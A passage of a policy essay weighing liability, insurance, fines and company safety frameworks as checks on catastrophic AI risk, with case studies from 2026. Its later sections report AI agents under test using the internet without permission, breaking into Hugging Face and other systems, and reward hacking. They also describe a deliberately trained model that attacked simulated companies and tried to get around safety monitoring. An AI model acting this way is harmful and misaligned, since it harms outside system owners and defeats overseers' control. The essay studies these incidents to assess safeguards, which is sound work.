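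A pilot who flies for pleasure can reasonably accept the danger, because he enjoys flying, can stay on the ground in bad weather, and nobody has overruled him. AI executives have similar advantages over the public, since they expect most of the profit and can stop the work if they become frightened. They may feel that a risk is worth taking because they chose it, even though most of the people exposed to it did not.

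Askell and colleagues call an AI system responsibly developed only if most people would tolerate its risks and accept the quality of the evidence used to estimate them. An executive doesn't meet either condition by being willing to live near her own data centre.

In the model, if the public wanted an imposed risk to be ten times lower than the planner's 1 in 8 million, the extra safety would cost only about $2.3 billion. It would cost far more if safety spending worked less well, and no amount of money would be enough if engineers didn't know how to reduce the risk further.

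### Customers and reputation

Society can try to make developers take other people's losses into account by making those losses expensive for the developers. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang rely partly on customers to do this, since customers can abandon a product that behaves badly.

Customers need to know which products are dangerous before they can avoid them. Askell and colleagues note that people can't judge the safety of aviation software for themselves, and that complex AI models are similarly hard to assess. Customers could wait for failures to become known, but they would be in danger in the meantime, and even one catastrophic failure could do unacceptable harm.

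Even a well-informed customer has little reason to pay for a stranger's safety. When a court uses software to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime, for example, biased predictions harm the defendant rather than the institution that bought the software. Future generations can't put any pressure on developers as customers. According to Askell and colleagues, Microsoft has called for regulation of facial recognition partly because a company might not recover the cost of safeguards against misuse.

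Market pressure leads developers to fix some failures. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects developers to work hard to stop chatbots from inventing facts, because these errors annoy customers and keep AI out of banks and other cautious businesses. A company that solved this problem would win customers from its rivals. But a safeguard against a rare catastrophe makes no visible difference on an ordinary day, so it gives a company little advantage.

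Trout finds some evidence of this neglect in a survey in which 70 percent of machine learning experts wanted safety research prioritized more. When the question's examples of safety research included work on biased decisions, about as many experts wanted it prioritized more, but fewer wanted "much more". He thinks this suggests that developers particularly neglect catastrophic risks. But the question asked about priorities, not what companies were doing, so the result could just mean that many experts consider bias less important.

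Drug companies also gain from getting to market quickly, but they don't usually compete by skipping safety tests. Askell and colleagues think this is most likely because regulation, liability and customers together have already made established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. If so, customers alone are unlikely to make AI developers do the same.

### What lawsuits can and cannot do

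Liability could shift the public's losses to a developer by making it compensate the people it harms. But Bengio and colleagues say it is unclear whether existing law suits general-purpose AI. A victim may be unable to trace an injury to a particular design choice, especially since companies keep much of their risk management private. The company that trained the model, the one that built an application with it, and the user who gave the instructions may also share responsibility.

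Even if a court could solve all of these problems, it couldn't collect more than the company owns. Shavell calls a company "judgment proof" if it can't pay for all the harm it caused. In one of his examples, an electricity company with $100 million in assets is considering building a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in damage. The company might build the plant when it shouldn't, and it might spend too little on making the plant safe.

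The legal rule affects how much care a company takes. Strict liability makes a company pay for any harm it causes, while a negligence rule makes it pay only if it took less care than the law requires. In Shavell's model, the law requires the level of care that minimises the total cost of care and accidents for everyone. He shows that a negligence rule can make a company take that much care even if it couldn't pay for all the harm, because meeting the standard frees it from all liability.

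Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion could cause $2.5 trillion in damage, with the same starting risk and value of k as before. Under strict liability, it considers only the $1 trillion it could lose, so it spends $4.6 billion on care and leaves a risk of 1 in 1,000. A negligence rule would require it to spend $5.5 billion, which lowers the risk to 1 in 2,500. It would comply, because if it spent only $4.6 billion, it could also expect to pay $1 billion in damages, for a total of $5.6 billion.

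But if the possible damage were $5 trillion, meeting the standard would cost $6.2 billion. Negligence would still cost $5.6 billion, so the developer would choose it. In this model, the rule stops deterring negligence once the company's assets fall below about 37 percent of the harm it could cause, and no company has assets close to that share of the losses from a global catastrophe.

A negligence rule also requires courts to know how much care is enough. Trout says courts tend to compare a company's behaviour with the best practices in its industry. A developer that tests too little may therefore escape liability if every other developer does the same.

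#### When limited assets matter less, or more

Limited assets don't always make a company careless. Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that their effect depends largely on how precautions work, and *When Will Judgment Proof Injurers Take Too Much Precaution?* discusses conditions under which such a company takes too much care. One reason is that victims can't collect money the company has already spent on safety. If a company has a 10 percent chance of an accident that bankrupts it, it has a 10 percent chance of losing the money it would spend on safety anyway, so a $1 billion precaution effectively costs it only $900 million. The discount is only as large as the chance of such an accident, so it makes little difference for rare disasters.

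The excess of caution can't occur with precautions that make an accident smaller but no less likely. More worryingly, developers may have too little reason to take such precautions. Suppose a $1 billion shutdown system would reduce the damage from an AI accident from $5 trillion to $3 trillion. A developer worth $1 trillion would go bankrupt either way, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to buy the system, even though it would save other people $2 trillion in an accident. The du Ponts' thick walls were also this kind of precaution, but they kept the damage small enough for the owners to benefit.

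Trout doubts that limited assets are the main problem at the leading AI companies. Using 2025 figures, he concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily pay $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company, while many start-ups would go bankrupt. He was unsure about OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both grown a great deal since. He also suspects that Sam Altman and Elon Musk would behave much as they do now if their companies had to keep $20 billion in cash for accidents.

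His conclusion is reasonable for a $20 billion accident, but it doesn't apply to a $20 trillion one. He also criticises the simple model for ignoring future profits and goals other than money. A company that expects to earn far more in future has more to lose than its current assets, which makes it more careful. But a founder who hopes to change the course of history may think winning is worth the risk of bankruptcy.

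#### Charging for near misses

Some legal scholars want courts to use punitive damages, which go beyond compensation, to make developers pay for the risk of disasters too costly for any company to cover. After a smaller accident, a court would add a charge for the catastrophe that the same behaviour might have caused. The company and the court would both still exist at that point, which might not be true after a catastrophe.

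Suppose a careless practice is 100 times as likely to cause a small accident as a disaster costing $10 trillion. For the developer's expected payments to cover the expected cost of the disaster, each small accident would have to cost it an extra $100 billion. A very large company might be able to pay that. If small accidents were only 20 times as likely as the disaster, the charge would have to be $500 billion, which many developers could not pay.

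The court would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened, and experts on each side would offer very different numbers. Some disasters might also come without smaller accidents first. If a system behaved well until it was strong enough to escape, a court would never have an occasion to charge its developer. Tan's proposed deposit avoids this problem because the developer pays it before launch.

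### Compulsory insurance

A developer that can't pay for the damage from a disaster could buy insurance, but it has little reason to do so voluntarily, because part of the premium would cover losses that would otherwise fall on its victims. Shavell shows that in this situation, a company concerned only with its average profit would buy no insurance, so a government that wanted it insured would have to require it.

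Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, explains how requiring insurance could help. Suppose a person with $100,000 has a 1 percent chance of causing $1 million in damage. Without insurance, he would pay $1,000 on average, because he can't lose more than he has. If the law makes him buy $500,000 of cover at a fair price, the premium is $5,000, and he may decide that the activity isn't worth it. If the insurer can see how careful he is, a precaution that cuts the risk by a tenth of a percentage point saves him $500 in premiums. Without insurance, the same precaution would save him $100 in expected damages.

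If an insurer can't see how careful policyholders are, insurance can make them more careless. Their premiums don't depend on what they do, and the insurer will pay for much of the damage. Paying the premium also leaves them with less of their own money to lose. Shavell adds that compulsory cover may stop some people from doing things that are worth the risk, because they can't afford the premium. In AI, this could leave the largest companies with fewer small competitors.

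Insurers would therefore have to know enough about AI safety to recognise it. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI but says it did not fund his research, thinks insurers learn more about risks that could ruin them, and he cites studies of pollution insurance in support. Insurance against frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless, or improved their behaviour only slightly. Insurance against catastrophic pollution, such as oil spills and leaking storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm. American Nuclear Insurers employs nuclear engineers, inspects power plants regularly and bases premiums on what it finds.

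Existing insurance policies would offer little protection against an AI catastrophe. Trout reports that they almost always exclude warlike acts, radiation and failures of critical infrastructure, and that they cap the payout on a single claim. He thinks a law requiring many companies to buy about $100 million of general AI cover would change little, because insurers could keep these exclusions and wouldn't study any one developer closely.

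He proposes that a few leading developers should each have to buy at least $2 billion of cover without those exclusions. They could not use a "captive", an insurer that they own and that covers only them. Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell much more than $500 million, so he wants developers to form a joint insurance company called a mutual. If they failed to agree, the government would make the insurance industry provide the cover.

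Two billion dollars is a tiny fraction of what a trillion-dollar company already stands to lose, so in the model above this policy would hardly change the company's spending on safety. Any benefit would have to come from the insurer's inspections and research, and from its power to refuse cover. A mutual could also make developers watch each other, as American nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. But the developers would own the mutual, and it would never have to pay for damage above its limit. Trout replies that companies' efforts probably stop increasing once the possible damages are large enough. If he is right, a very high limit isn't necessary, but he doesn't measure where that point lies for AI.

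Trout also discusses an objection by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who studied insurance against cyberattacks and expect insurers to struggle to price a particular AI company's risk. He accepts that this will be hard, but notes that insurers can refuse to cover a company unless it adopts specific precautions, as some cyber insurers do with secure logins. His case studies suggest that insurers price a catastrophe fairly well once they have thought of it. The attacks of 11 September 2001 caught terrorism insurers completely off guard, but governments hadn't foreseen them either.

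Insurance suits accidents better than deliberate misuse. A kidnapper may demand more if he expects an insurer to pay, and a company that improves its security may only divert attackers to another company. Insurers have sometimes managed these problems, but Trout says they face extra difficulties when someone intends the harm. Compulsory insurance could therefore be weakest against misuse by customers, where a developer's self-interest also gives the public weak protection.

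No private company can insure against human extinction. For disasters too large for private insurers to cover, Trout suggests that the government could charge developers a premium based on their risk, in effect a tax, and spend some of the money on safety. In the earlier example, a charge equal to everyone's expected loss would be $7.6 trillion if the developer left a risk of 1 in 1,050, but $1 billion if it cut the risk to the planner's 1 in 8 million. Even an entirely selfish developer would choose the lower risk.

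The weakness of the tax is that it requires measuring the risk, and nobody can measure a risk this small from trials alone. The tax would therefore depend on expert opinion, and a developer could save more by persuading the experts than by making its system safer.

### Fines and rules

A regulator can avoid some of this difficulty by fining companies for unsafe behaviour before it causes harm. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) explains that the European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents. A developer that breaks these rules can be fined up to 3 percent of its turnover.

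For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine is $1.5 billion. The developer in the model would ignore a fine that a regulator could impose only after a disaster, since $1.5 billion is well below the $10 billion at which it starts to spend anything. A fine for skipping a required evaluation is much more effective. A company that would save $500 million by skipping the evaluation should comply if it sees more than a one in three chance of getting caught and paying the maximum.

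Fines work best on duties that an inspector can check. The maximum fine depends on a company's sales, not on how many people it endangers, so a large developer might still break a rule and pay the fine if doing so would put it months ahead of its rivals. A regulator that could also stop a release would deter such a company more, because the delay would take away the lead it was trying to gain.

Deciding what to require is harder than setting the fine. Schuett and colleagues compare specific rules, such as an exact procedure for testing a model, with broad principles, such as a duty to make it safe and secure. Specific rules are easier to enforce, but they can go out of date and lead companies to follow the wording without making their models safer. Broad principles adapt better to new dangers, but they leave companies less sure of what they must do and make compliance harder for regulators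 to judge.

Schuett and colleagues recommend starting mostly with principles, under close supervision by regulators and independent experts, and adding more specific rules as people learn what works. They assume that developers' incentives do not match the public interest, but also that developers are in the best position to invent new safety practices, because regulators have limited expertise and information. Such a regulator can insist that a developer take the public's losses seriously, but it has to learn much of what it knows about the danger from the company it supervises.

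## How AI companies have acted on the danger they describe

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published promises about how they will guard against dangers from their own systems. In 2026 some of those systems broke into other organisations' computers, so people can now compare what the companies promised with what they did after an accident.

### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. Its announcement, *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), warned that such systems could lead to "the disempowerment of humanity or even human extinction", perhaps within the decade. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20 percent of the computing power the company had secured by then. The self-protection argument predicts this kind of behaviour, since people who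 saw a danger to their own lives promised resources to reduce it.

OpenAI's Superalignment team lasted less than a year. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites about six people who knew the team's work. They said that it never received anything close to the promised 20 percent and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. In May 2024 the team's two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left the company, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25 people. Leike wrote publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled for computing power. Kahn's sources were anonymous and OpenAI did not answer his questions, but Leike's statement supports part of their account.

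The pledge was also vague. One source told Kahn that nobody had defined how to count the 20 percent, which could have meant that much in each of the four years or that much spread across all four. If OpenAI's computing power had doubled every year, the team would have received about 5 percent of everything the company used over the four years under the first reading, and just over 1 percent under the second. OpenAI could therefore have kept its promise while using very little of its computing power to address a danger that it said might kill everyone.

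Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied to Leike that safety work had to match the stakes of each new model. They put more weight on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. This is a respectable view, close to Yann LeCun's. A company can lose faith in a research team's method and close the team while still caring about the danger. But that is a better explanation for closing the team than for managers refusing it chips while the public promise still stood.

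Office politics probably mattered too. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted with OpenAI's board to dismiss Altman, who soon returned. Without Sutskever, nobody on the team had enough influence to win the argument over chips. Another source said the shortage had existed from the beginning. If the five are right, OpenAI's spending on reducing the risk of extinction depended partly on the outcome of a boardroom dispute.

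Frightened employees also had a financial reason to keep quiet. Kahn reports that OpenAI made departing staff sign agreements that let it take back shares they had already earned if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about this provision and was embarrassed by it. He said OpenAI had never used it and would change the paperwork. Even unused, the provision could have discouraged the people who knew most about the danger from warning outsiders.

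### Safeguards that depend on a rival's

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers would make it add safeguards or stop. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. It deals only with severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing a model that reaches a level called High, and must also have them during development if the model reaches the higher level, Critical.

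A clause in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI's public summary, says "we may adjust our requirements." OpenAI would first have to confirm what the rival had done, publicly acknowledge that it was changing its requirements, and conclude that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It would also have to remain more careful than the rival. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism within a day of publication.

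The reasoning behind the clause is fairly good for misuse. If a criminal can already get help with a weapon from a careless company's model, OpenAI prevents less harm by refusing to help him. The reasoning is much weaker for loss of control, because one uncontrolled system does not make another safer. If two systems each have an independent 5 percent chance of escaping, the chance that at least one escapes is nearly 10 percent.

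The condition about overall risk also allows many small increases. If the risk is already 10 percent and ten companies each relax their safeguards enough to add half a percentage point, together they add about five points, even though each can honestly call its own contribution minor.

OpenAI's promise about Critical models is stronger. It will "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. But OpenAI writes that standard itself. An internal group of safety leaders advises on whether a model's safeguards are good enough, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision. A halt therefore lasts only until the company is satisfied with its own safeguards. By August 2026, OpenAI thought its forthcoming Astra models might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

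### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic published the first of these frameworks, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In the original policy, Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. This commitment was close to LeCun's advice not to build a system you realise is unsafe.

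The company gave up that commitment in February 2026, when it rewrote the policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- **Unclear evidence.** Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But those tests could not show that the risk was high, and longer studies ended after more powerful models had already arrived.
- **Slow governments.** Anthropic had hoped that its warnings would lead governments to act. It found that they had become more interested in competitiveness and economic growth.
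- **Safeguards beyond one company's reach.** Anthropic cited a RAND report that calls security against the most capable states "currently not possible".

Anthropic said it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels of protection so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the purpose of the policy. Changing the policy openly was more honest than quietly lowering the standard. But the third reason also shows a large change from the old pledge, which required the company to stop if it could not make its models safe, because Anthropic now treats that inability as a reason not to promise to stop.

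Anthropic's main argument, in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), is that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic conceded that this situation had "not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer quotes Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, as telling Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

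This argument assumes that one's own company is safer than its rivals. The argument may be correct, but those rivals could make it too.

The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two situations. The first is when it is clearly ahead and no competitor will soon have a similarly capable model. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained, or until it thinks it has lost its lead. The second is when all of its leading competitors can show that their models are safe. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs. Neither commitment covers a close race against at least one careless rival, when the public would most need a frightened developer to stop.

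Anthropic softened this a little in later revisions of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. The July 2026 version says the company "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. This leaves the decision to executives at the time, whereas the original pledge was supposed to settle it before commercial pressure arrived.

The old policy had some effect. Anthropic says the policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. Governments in California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require such frameworks. The new policy requires Anthropic to publish a report on its risks every three to six months, in some cases with outside review.

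In one of these reports, Anthropic disclosed a serious lapse. It had introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but they did not run on its contractors' conversations with its models until April 2026, and 133 million conversations went unfiltered, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic already had the safeguard but overlooked a place that needed it. Caring more about safety might have led somebody to check sooner, but Anthropic would not necessarily have found the gap. The disclosure suggests that the reporting requirement can do some good.

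### The break-ins of 2026

To measure how well their models could hack, both companies tested them with some safeguards off. During these tests, both companies' models entered other people's computer systems. The table compares how the companies responded. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks.

| | OpenAI, Hugging Face attack | Anthropic, three incidents |
|---|---|---|
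| Who was harmed | Hugging Face, which lost some private data and passwords, and a customer of another cloud company | The owners of the systems that Claude models entered |
| When it happened | July | From April |
| First warning inside the company | Late May | None noticed for about three months |
| When the company investigated | 19 July, finding the link to Hugging Face on 20 July | From 23 July |
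| When it told the public | 21 July | 30 July |
| What it stopped | The tests, reinforcement learning on its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Hacking tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk reinforcement learning |
| For how long | Two weeks for the training of models for release, and until 28 August for the largest run | Briefly for tests inside the company, and several weeks for the training, some of which was still on hold on 31 August |

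In a separate incident, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's tests.

The companies themselves reported most of these details, in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The dates of Anthropic's first incident and of its review come from a follow-up letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar, which summarised Anthropic's answers to him.

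Outsiders have checked part of OpenAI's account. For METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two people from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. They said that, apart from redactions noted in the report, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. Six days is a short time to examine an attack that took place over weeks, but most AI companies have never let outsiders look this closely at an accident. Anthropic has said it also plans to work with METR on a review of its own incidents.

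### What the companies noticed first

OpenAI had several chances to stop the attack on Hugging Face but "missed and failed to act on several warning signs", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). An internal team saw agents using the internet without permission in late May, more than six weeks before the breach. On 4 July, the agents' activity knocked out one of OpenAI's internal services. The security team opened an investigation the next day and repaired the service, and the tests were running again by 8 July. The people in charge of that response did not know how much the agents had been communicating with one another, and by 11 July the agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

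At OpenAI, the people who restarted the tests were not the ones who first saw the warning signs. LeCun's advice does not account for this possibility. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules about who must respond to a warning and who can stop a run. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. Because such a rule does not depend on anyone feeling afraid, it may still work after employees have grown used to the danger.

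OpenAI reacted both times to trouble in its own systems. The July repair followed a failure of its service, and the alert on 19 July concerned suspicious use of its credentials. Hugging Face discovered the attack on itself without OpenAI's help. It published the news on 16 July and reported the intrusion to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. A company can see its own computers better than anyone else's. This is also the weakness in the scope premise, because a developer that watches for threats to itself may be slow to notice that it is harming others.

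OpenAI already had tools that would have helped. It monitored the written reasoning of many models in training and of most of its staff's coding agents, but not of the models in these tests. When it later ran its current monitoring on records of the attack, it found that the security team would have been alerted more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. It also found that its models were over 100 times less likely to attack its infrastructure when they ran with the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get.

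Testing the models without all of their usual protections made sense, because protections can hide what a model can do. But that does little to justify leaving out the monitoring, which could have run without making the tests easier or harder. OpenAI knew how to reduce this danger and had done so where its customers were exposed.

In early April, Anthropic's security team began strengthening defences across the company, partly because its Mythos model had become valuable enough to attract well-funded attackers. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. In the same month, a Claude model entered an outside system for the first time, and nobody at Anthropic noticed until July. The incidents took place in a testing partner's computing environment, where the internet connection was open by mistake.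 Anthropic admitted that its security work had overlooked tests, "and third-party evaluations above all".

The April effort was expensive, and it also protected the public, because a stolen model could be used against anyone. But it protected the company's own property best. The gap was in tests run on other people's computers, where outsiders were at risk and the company had less to lose.

### The case that self-interest worked

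The companies' responses are some of the best evidence for the self-protection argument. Nobody had died, and neither company describes a regulator ordering it to stop. OpenAI still delayed its most advanced research, at what it called "significant cost". It also moved staff to security and safety work, and required monitoring of its more capable models during tests and during training that uses tools. Anthropic stopped some of its training for weeks, although it had promised to delay in only two situations, neither of which involves an accident.

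One company's accident also made another more careful. Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review it began two days later, in which it found incidents of its own that it then published. It also asked the outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to isolate their test systems, check that every task has a solution and monitor the models as they work. American nuclear operators learned from Three Mile Island in much the same way.

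Anthropic also took some precautions before any outsider knew of a problem. In February it threw away three days of training on Mythos Preview after noticing signs of reward hacking, in which a model earns rewards by cheating instead of doing the task. In April it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month. It found problems in more than 10 percent of the training environments it was using and brought those back only after fixing them.

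To see what these efforts prevented, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks that had rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations that drew on the year's incidents, this model attacked simulated companies and tried to get around safety monitoring. None of the released Claude models that Anthropic tested in the same cyber simulations behaved as badly. Anthropic ran the experiment itself, and because it compared normal models with one trained on unusually bad tasks, the results don't show how much difference the April freeze made. But they are reasonable evidence that care during training can reduce a danger to outsiders.

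### The case that it came too late

Critics can point out that OpenAI's longer pause came after its agents had attacked another company, and that its short interruption in early July ended before anybody understood the problem. The Office of Rep. Casar argues in its letter that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught its incidents. Without the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic might have taken much longer to find them.

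The pauses were also short. Under the rule for waiting described earlier, even a small fear justifies a two-week delay. Suppose an executive has a 0.4 percent chance of dying in any year and believes that launching now would carry a 10 percent risk of killing her. If she cares only about surviving, she should wait two weeks if the delay would cut that risk by just 0.014 percentage points, or about 1 in 7,000. A company that waits mainly loses money and falls behind competitors, so a two-week delay shows that it values safety somewhat more than two weeks' progress. By comparison, the biologists who feared recombinant DNA stopped some of their experiments for about seven months, although nobody had been hurt.

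The length of the pauses matters less than what the companies learned during them, and the evidence on that is mixed. Both companies resumed with better isolation and monitoring, which should prevent many similar accidents. But Anthropic later wrote that its checks before release had not shown that its models could misbehave this badly. It added tests for that behaviour, but said the most worrying behaviour was still difficult to find before release. If so, a longer pause would have helped only if researchers had known how to use the extra time.

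Ordinary work pressure weakened even the existing precautions. In the spring, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. Its automated monitors flagged some flawed tasks, but human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. The reviewers may simply have been overloaded, but falling behind schedule also gives a reviewer a reason to hope that a warning is mistaken, which is how motivated reasoning usually starts.

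### What moved the companies

The agents attacked computers and threatened nobody's life, so neither company could have been acting mainly to protect its staff from immediate injury. Fear for their own lives could have influenced staff only if the incidents made them more worried about stronger systems. OpenAI did describe the attack as a "warning shot" and wrote that its models were approaching a level that could allow "real loss of control". Such worry could also explain why it held back its largest training run, which was likely to produce a more capable model. But OpenAI may simply not have wanted to train its most valuable model on a network it couldn't trust, since agents had gained control of part of its research computers.

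Reputation must have mattered as well. By the time OpenAI discovered its role, Hugging Face had gone to the police and published an account, so keeping quiet would have been very risky. Anthropic was under less pressure, but it was preparing to sell shares, and a company that hides a break-in from investors may face lawsuits. Planned share sales make another accident more expensive, but they also give executives a reason to show that the business is still growing, which makes a long pause less attractive.

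Customers probably had little influence on the first decisions. OpenAI said the attack had not affected its products or its customers' data, so customers had no direct harm to complain about. Legislators asked questions afterwards, although both companies could have expected them to.

Conscience is hard to separate from these motives, but the least profitable repairs offer a clue. Throwing away three days of training may have been good business, since customers don't want a model that cheats on their tasks. Another of Anthropic's repairs is harder to explain as good business. The company found that it had accidentally trained some models on their written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this might teach a model to hide what it is really doing. Customers would hardly notice the repair. It makes most sense for people who worry about losing control of a future system, though we can't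 tell from it whether they worry about themselves, their families or everyone else.

The evidence therefore fits commercial self-interest at least as well as fear of physical harm. The motive would matter next time, because a company protecting its reputation has less reason to stop if nobody outside knows about the problem, while one whose staff are afraid should react the same way whether or not the problem is public. Anthropic's conduct before July suggests that it sometimes does, but OpenAI's handling of the warnings in May is harder to reconcile with fear of its own models.

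### Whether each company should slow down alone

In August 2026, Anthropic distinguished two kinds of pacing. A worried company can do the first alone, by choosing safety over speed when the two conflict. Anthropic counted its own pauses as this kind. The second requires the industry to agree on a process that prevents rivals from competing by cutting corners. Anthropic said the world would benefit if the industry adopted a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism" for this second kind as soon as possible. Lawfulness matters because competitors that agree to hold back their products can break competition law.

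Dario Amodei argued publicly for a coordinated slowdown in his September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His company had just paused some of its own work when Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang defended the self-protection argument against him. They preferred to let each company hold back its own products.

Meta's delay of Muse, which Zuckerberg gave as his example, shows that a company can slow down alone, but Meta still expected to release the product. Amodei was worried about a race in which the careful company loses its influence. Each man also had something to gain from his position, since a coordinated slowdown could help a leading company keep its lead, and a company trying to catch up has more reason to oppose one. These interests are a reason to check their arguments but not to dismiss them.

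Anthropic has promised to match careful competitors, and OpenAI's policy lets it relax its safeguards if competitors are careless. The greatest weakness of both policies is that they depend on what a company can learn about its rivals, and this is also the strongest argument for coordination. If outside inspectors could show that every leading developer was taking adequate care, Anthropic would have to keep up and OpenAI would lose its main reason for relaxing. Without such inspectors, each company has to guess how careful the others are, and it can save money by assuming they are careless.
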